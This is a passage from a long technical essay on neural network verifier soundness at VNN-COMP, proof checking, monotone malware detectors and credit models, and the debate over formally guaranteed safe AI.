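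Verifiers are large programs, and their developers make ordinary programming mistakes too. VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, discourages wrong answers by awarding 10 points for a correct verdict, deducting 150 for a wrong one, and giving 0 for "unknown". Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16.

The organizers often don't know whether a property holds. If one verifier reports that it does and another that it doesn't, the second must supply a counterexample, which the organizers run through the network. If no verifier finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed.

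Two benchmarks can expose faulty verifiers because the right answer to each query is known in advance. Every query in SoundnessBench has a counterexample that standard searches are unlikely to find, so any verifier that reports a proof is wrong. SAT ReLU turns logical formulas into networks. Its developer generated 50 formulas that are true for some assignment of true and false to their variables and 50 that are true for none.

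Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 queries correctly on the SAT ReLU benchmark in 2025. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV solved fewer but made no errors. SobolBox gave 10 correct answers and received 33 penalties. It samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values, and its developer calls its reports of success "high-confidence but unsound".

On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 queries. NeuralSAT found 30 counterexamples but reported 12 false proofs, and CORA found no counterexamples and reported 18 false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which makes α,β-CROWN's result weaker evidence.

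The organizers scored the competition in two ways. The first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they ran it. The second also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to $10^{-6}$, because some worked on one machine but not on another. The table covers the competition's main track. Its "wrong" columns also count missing counterexamples.

| Verifier | Credited answers, exact rule | Wrong, exact rule | Wrong, with tolerance |
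|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

The tolerance turned 433 credited proofs into errors, including all 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench. The number of credited counterexamples stayed the same for every verifier, so under the exact rule the organizers must have credited both these proofs and the counterexamples that contradicted them.

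The CIFAR-100 image benchmark shows the effect. Under the exact rule, NNV came first with 190 proofs on 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples. At least 19 queries must therefore have had both a credited proof and a credited counterexample. With the tolerance, NNV received exactly 19 penalties. NNV has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these conflicting verdicts.

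Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for the July 2026 competition. A counterexample's input must meet the stated conditions exactly, and a fixed version of a reference program computes the output. Only an exact violation can prove another verifier wrong. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by up to $10^{-4}$ still earns full points but can't cause a penalty for anyone else. They acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so borderline cases still depend on its arithmetic.

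The tolerance causes a problem for monotonicity, which the 2026 competition tested with 50 new queries on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. If a query counts any fall in the output as a violation, a pair of identical inputs misses being a violation by exactly zero, so the tolerance would let it count as one. Requiring a fall of more than $10^{-4}$ would prevent this, but a proof would then rule out only falls larger than $10^{-4}$.

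In 2026, α,β-CROWN again came first. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second among 13 verifiers. Agate, which came last, had a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The organizers can catch an invalid counterexample immediately by running the network on it, but they have no such test for a false report that no counterexample exists.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

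A proof-producing verifier addresses this by outputting a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the hiring score on the box where neither input exceeds 0.89, the proof has the same two cases as before. If the ReLU is off, the slope in experience is 1. If it is on, $x_1+x_2$ must be at least 1.8, which is impossible because the box limits the sum to 1.78.

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover everything and that the inequalities add up as stated. It can do this with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the proof. A bug in the verifier might then produce a proof that fails the check, but it couldn't make a false proof pass. Larger networks need this kind of argument for each of many cases, so proofs can become very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) is part of the research on shortening them. Kaulen and colleagues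 name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

A correct proof about real numbers doesn't cover rounding, as the false certificates from the formally verified certifier showed. The proof has to include the rounding errors or leave a large enough margin for them. The hiring proof has a margin of 0.02, while rounding in single precision changes $x_1+x_2-1.8$ by less than a millionth. The ReLU therefore stays off in the deployed program too, and the program returns $x_1$ exactly. If the box had limits of exactly 0.9, there would be no margin, and rounding could switch the ReLU on at the corner.

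## When the property holds but the model still fails

A network that returns 0.5 for every applicant would pass every check described so far, but its output doesn't distinguish good applicants from bad ones.

A score can also rise strictly with experience and still rank people badly. In the hiring example, the correct score is experience, $x_1$, and the employer has no view about salary, $x_2$. The score $x_2+0.01x_1$ rises with experience at every salary. But it gives 0.501 to an applicant with $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=0.5$, and only 0.309 to one with $x_1=0.9$ and $x_2=0.3$. Monotonicity restricts only comparisons between applicants with the same salary, so it doesn't apply to these two. Similarly, a robustness certificate can guarantee that a model's label stays the same under small changes to an input even when that label is wrong.

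*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) describes an approach from the US Federal Aviation Administration that separates "correctness" from "intent". Correctness means that a system does what its specification requires, and intent means that the specification captures the behavior people want. A proof of monotonicity addresses only whether the system meets its specification.

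### Malware detectors that additions can't fool

Many malware detectors examine features of a program, such as the functions it imports or the permissions it requests. Attackers often respond by adding harmless-looking features, since removing the suspicious ones could stop the malware from working. Suppose a detector gives two suspicious features the weights 3 and 2, gives every harmless feature the weight $-1$, and flags programs that score at least 4. Malware with both suspicious features scores 5. If its author adds two harmless features, it scores 3 and the detector no longer flags it.

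A monotone detector can't use negative weights here, so it ignores the harmless features and the malware still scores 5. In general, if $S$ is the set of features in a program and $A$ is any set of additions, monotonicity means that

$$f(S)\le f(S\cup A).$$

A flagged program therefore stays flagged no matter how much the attacker adds to it. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that security classifiers need properties like this one that hold for all inputs, because malware keeps changing and robustness around known samples may not extend to new ones.

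The drawback is that harmless features can no longer offset suspicious ones in a legitimate program. Suppose a legitimate program has the same two suspicious features and five harmless ones. The first detector gives it a score of 0 and lets it through, while the monotone detector gives it 5 and raises a false alarm. With any monotone detector, a legitimate program that contains every feature of some piece of malware scores at least as high as the malware, so any threshold that catches the malware also flags the legitimate program.

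### Early results and a deployed system

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained monotone tree ensembles on data from 1.1 million Windows programs. They first considered which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. An attacker can remove a program's digital signature but cannot easily get a trusted company to sign malware, so they set the signature feature to 1 when the company's signature was missing. They combined the features for different packers (tools that hide a program's contents) because attackers can switch between packers. They also dropped features that attackers can change freely, such as network addresses. About half of the original 200,000 features remained.

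With about 1% false alarms, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware and an ordinary one caught 74.6%. Incer and colleagues call this difference the cost of security. But the monotone detector also used fewer features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from monotonicity and how much from the missing features.

Monotonicity didn't keep a malware detector accurate as malware changed, as it didn't keep Tan's credit model accurate on inflated exposures. Trained on data up to March 2013, the monotone detector caught 57% of the malware that appeared next, with a false alarm rate of 1.0%. On data from June 2014, it caught 44%, with a false alarm rate of 4.6%. The ordinary detector's detection rate also fell, from 68% to 47%.

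Incer and colleagues recovered most of the lost detection by flagging a program if either of two detectors flagged it. One such pair caught 73% of malware with 1.1% false alarms. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and no permitted change could hide those programs. An attacker could still alter the other 17% that the pair caught to evade detection.

Microsoft followed this work and in late 2018 added monotone models to its antivirus service alongside the ordinary ones. They detect less malware overall, but one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models miss. Microsoft doesn't say how many false alarms they add. Another learned model combines the verdicts. The either-or rule of Incer and colleagues preserves the guarantee, but a learned combination preserves it only if an ordinary model's verdict of "clean" can't override a monotone model's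 verdict of "malicious".

Microsoft also describes attackers who impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates. Incer and colleagues used a signature feature that depends on attackers being unable to do this. They reduced the risk by accepting only well-known signers that had never signed malware in their data. If an attacker did obtain such a signature, the feature would drop from 1 to 0 and the score could fall, even though the detector would still be monotone. Microsoft's monotone models avoid the problem by ignoring certificates.

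Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied non-negative weights to MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. They attacked it by appending unused sections to 1,000 malicious files. The constraint reduced the share that escaped detection from 95.4% to 0.6%, but it also reduced the share of unaltered malware caught from 97.2% to 88.8%. A spam filter with non-negative weights resisted every added word, but its accuracy on one dataset fell from 96.5% to 82.6%.

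Fleshman and colleagues had expected no file to escape detection, and they traced the 0.6% that did to padding. MalConv fills the space after each file with a special value to bring the input to 2.1 million bytes. It had learned to treat this value as a weak sign of malware, probably because malware files were smaller on average and so had more padding. Appending a section to a file replaced some of the padding, which removed some of that sign from the network's input.

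One proposed fix was to prevent the padding value from having any effect, but *Mal2GCN* (2021) identifies a more basic fault. MalConv uses a table to turn each byte into eight numbers, and keeping the weights non-negative, even those in the table, doesn't make the network monotone. Byte values are just codes, so changing one to another can lower some of the eight numbers even if none is negative.

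### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The guarantee in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) holds only if the detector is monotone in its features and the attacker cannot lower any feature. The second condition fails for common features such as the share of each character in a program's readable text. If 100 of the text's 1,000 characters are "e", adding 1,000 characters other than "e" lowers the share of "e" from 10% to 5%.

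Eight automated attacks were run on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. With EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, some of which are proportions, a monotone network withstood every attack on 71.5% of the programs, compared with 82.0% for an unconstrained network. Monotonicity in the wrong features therefore gave no protection.

In a test with 40 features chosen because attackers can't easily lower them, no attack succeeded against either the monotone network or the unconstrained one, so the test showed no benefit from monotonicity. The unconstrained network also had a much higher AUC (89.9% compared with 69.0%). The monotone network's advantage is that its proof also covers attacks nobody has tried, as long as they only raise the features.

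Gimenez and colleagues also trained a network to combine features so that known attacks can't lower the combinations. For example, replacing one system call with an equivalent one lowers the count of the first and raises the count of the second but leaves their sum unchanged. This network withstood the attacks on 96.0% of programs, with an AUC of 93.0%. It learned from 1,033 examples of attacks, and its guarantee covers only changes like those.

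In *More Is Never Less* (November 2026), Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro compared malware detectors on 224,965 Android apps. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it monthly with 400 newly labeled apps, and measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from legitimate apps into malware. An attacker with full knowledge of the model hid 64.4% of the malware that one ordinary detector had caught, and at least 95.7% for each of the others. No attack hid any malware from the monotone detectors.

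The next table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The middle column gives the scores when the full-knowledge attacker altered all the malware and the altered apps also entered the monthly updates. The monotone detectors scored the same with and without the attack.

| Type of detector | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Monotone |
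|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| Feed-forward network | 37.5 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| Network for sets of features | 48.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

Monotonicity reduced the F1 score by between 20% and 65%. For the feed-forward network, it reduced the score more than the attack did, so a developer who cared only about detection under this attack would choose the ordinary version. For the last type, the monotone version scored slightly higher under attack but much lower without one. Its advantage under attack grew to about eight points when the attacker also tried to keep altered apps out of the monthly updates.

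The last row is the design Herzog and colleagues propose. An unrestricted network turns each feature, such as the name of a permission, into a list of non-negative numbers. The detector keeps the highest number in each position and adds them up using non-negative weights. If an app's features give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), the detector keeps (0.9, 0.4). Adding a feature with (0.3, 0.8) changes this to (0.9, 0.8), and adding a feature can never lower either number.

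In the network that takes a maximum, only the final weights need to be restricted, because taking the maximum already preserves order. In the ordinary feed-forward network, restricting only the last layer didn't stop the full-knowledge attack. The unrestricted layers could undo the order, as in the language model with only some monotone layers.

The new design also reads features that did not exist during training, whereas the others use a fixed list of 10,000. This helps reduce the unavoidable false alarms, because with more features a legitimate app is less likely to contain everything a malicious one does. Herzog and colleagues put the share of malware whose features all appear in a single legitimate app at 32% with the fixed list and 3% with all features.

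### What the guarantee leaves open to attackers

The guarantee covers only malware that the detector already catches. Herzog and colleagues rightly exclude malware that a detector misses from the start when they calculate evasion rates, but this makes a rate of zero easy to misread, because a detector that never flagged anything would also have no evasions.

The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who remove, replace or disguise suspicious features. Herzog and colleagues call removal and disguise feasible when they define the attacks they consider, but later call removing such features without breaking the malware an open problem. A defender should assume that attackers can do it. Fleshman and colleagues claim only that blocking additions forces attackers to use methods that take more effort.

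Monotonicity also does not protect against tampering with the training data. An attacker who could add suspicious features to legitimate training examples might teach a detector to give those features little weight, and the detector would still be monotone.

### Constraints that don't match reality

A developer can also enforce a relationship that isn't true. Suppose borrowers fall into three equal groups with low, average and high credit utilization, and their default rates are 4%, 2% and 6%. If a lender requires that a model's predicted risk never fall as utilization rises, the estimates with the lowest squared error are 3%, 3% and 6%. The model is monotone, but its estimates are wrong for two thirds of the borrowers.

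Reversing a constraint is a more obvious mistake. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tested this deliberately with tree-based credit models. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the original constraints reduced the AUC by 0.2% and the reversed ones reduced it by 21.2%. The paper treats this contrast as evidence that the original directions were right. It is reasonable evidence for the overall direction, but a small loss in AUC doesn't show that the relationship is monotone everywhere. If few borrowers have low utilization, a wrong constraint in that range hardly affects the AUC.

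Features that can't change alone cause a different problem. Suppose a credit score is $2g-3n$, where $g$ is the number of accounts in good standing and $n$ is the total number of accounts. The score rises with $g$ and falls with $n$, as the lender wants. But if a borrower whose accounts are all in good standing opens another and pays it on time, both $g$ and $n$ rise by one, and the score falls by 1. The constraint on $g$ covers only the case in which $n$ stays fixed, meaning that a bad account becomes a good one. If $b=n-g$ is the number of bad accounts, the score equals $-g-3b$, so adding a good account lowers it when $b$ is fixed. It is therefore useful to choose features that can change separately before imposing constraints, as Kitouni and colleagues' warning about linked features also suggests.

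### Unfair comparisons between features

A model can satisfy correct constraints on separate features and still rate a less serious problem as worse than a more serious one. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* gives an example in which the fitted model adds one risk for the number of payments 30 to 59 days late and another for the number more than 60 days late.

| Payments 30–59 days late | Payments over 60 days late | True default risk | Fitted risk |
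|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The fitted risk never falls when either count rises, and if the data contain no borrowers with one payment of each kind, the model fits the data perfectly. But it gives such a borrower a risk of 0.50, higher than the 0.40 it gives someone with two payments more than 60 days late. If borrowers learned that they could lower their estimated risk by delaying payment, few would stay in the category with the wrong estimate, so later data might never reveal the mistake.

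The missing requirement is called strong pairwise monotonicity. If $x_\beta$ is the more serious feature and $x_\gamma$ the less serious one, then for every $c>0$ and every starting point,

$$f(x_\beta,\,x_\gamma+c)\le f(x_\beta+c,\,x_\gamma).$$

Starting from one payment over 60 days late, another late payment of the less serious kind gives 0.50 and one of the more serious kind gives 0.40, so the model fails. A weaker version applies this comparison only when the two features start out equal. It suits cases such as recent and older late payments, where the effect of one more depends on how many there already are. The fitted model passes the weaker version. For instance, starting from no late payments, the less serious kind gives 0.20 and the more serious kind gives 0.30. A lender who chose that version would therefore still miss the problem.

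For additive models, the strong requirement can be very restrictive. The slope for the serious feature must be at least as large as the slope for the minor one, whatever values the two features take. If the serious feature's effect levels off anywhere, its slope there is zero, so the minor feature can have no effect. The paper therefore lets the model treat such features jointly and uses penalties to enforce the requirement. These penalties share the weakness of the earlier ones, which is that in practice they act only at sampled points.

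Violations also occur in models fitted to real data. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) found one between two features in an unconstrained credit model. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) attributes such patterns partly to sparse data at high values, which can lead a model to rank the wrong feature as more important. Once someone realizes that a pairwise requirement is needed, a verifier can check it much like an ordinary one, by finding the smallest difference between two slopes.

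### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

AI safety researchers disagree about how much can be formally guaranteed for more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes quantitative guarantees with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should include all future effects that matter to the specification, though it can omit others. Where feasible, it should overestimate the range of possible outcomes.

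Monotone malware detectors have the same structure on a small scale. The world model is that attackers can only increase feature values, the specification is that flagged programs stay flagged, and the proof of monotonicity serves as the verifier.

Critics doubt that anyone can make the world model and the specification accurate enough for the most serious dangers. A proof applies to a mathematical description, which for a physical system is approximate and depends on measurements that may be unavailable. One proposed use is a DNA synthesis machine that makes a sequence only after a proof that the risk of harm is low. Such a proof would need a model of how new biological material affects people. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says this sort of proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

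The failures of monotone detectors and credit models support the critics' view of where guarantees fail. The theorem about non-decreasing functions was correct in every case. The detectors' problems came from wrong assumptions about how changes to a program affect its features, involving padding, character shares that fall when other characters are added, and signatures that attackers might obtain. In the late-payment example, the specification was incomplete. Computer files and credit records are also far easier to describe than a human body.

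Supporters reply that developers can design systems that are easy to verify, rather than prove things about arbitrary ones. The work on monotonicity supports this. Non-negative weights give a short proof for a network of any size, while Alif and Afrin's verifier proved nothing about much smaller networks without that restriction. The Android results also show that a simple world model can be useful, since even an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could not succeed by adding code. But that guarantee covers only one kind of change to a file, so it is weak evidence that a similar approach could work for biological or social harms.

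Another reply is to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes doing this for a network that had learned to add. A program extracted the algorithm, rewrote it in Python and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. The talk calls this a toy example but argues that it makes it easier to defend a ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. The critic's talk also favors verified software but argues that it would be too uncompetitive to replace generally capable AI. Addition is an easy case because everyone agrees on the correct answer and the proof needs no model of the outside world.

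*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, including verified code, world models and systems built from smaller verified parts. It says that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct". It also notes a limit on turning learned knowledge into code: a physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually program that method, but not the one they use to recognize their mother.

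Automated theorem proving has improved quickly since 2024, which makes the proposed verifier more realistic but helps less with the parts of the proposal that critics dispute. A better prover would not have corrected the late-payment model, because nobody had specified the rule that the model broke.
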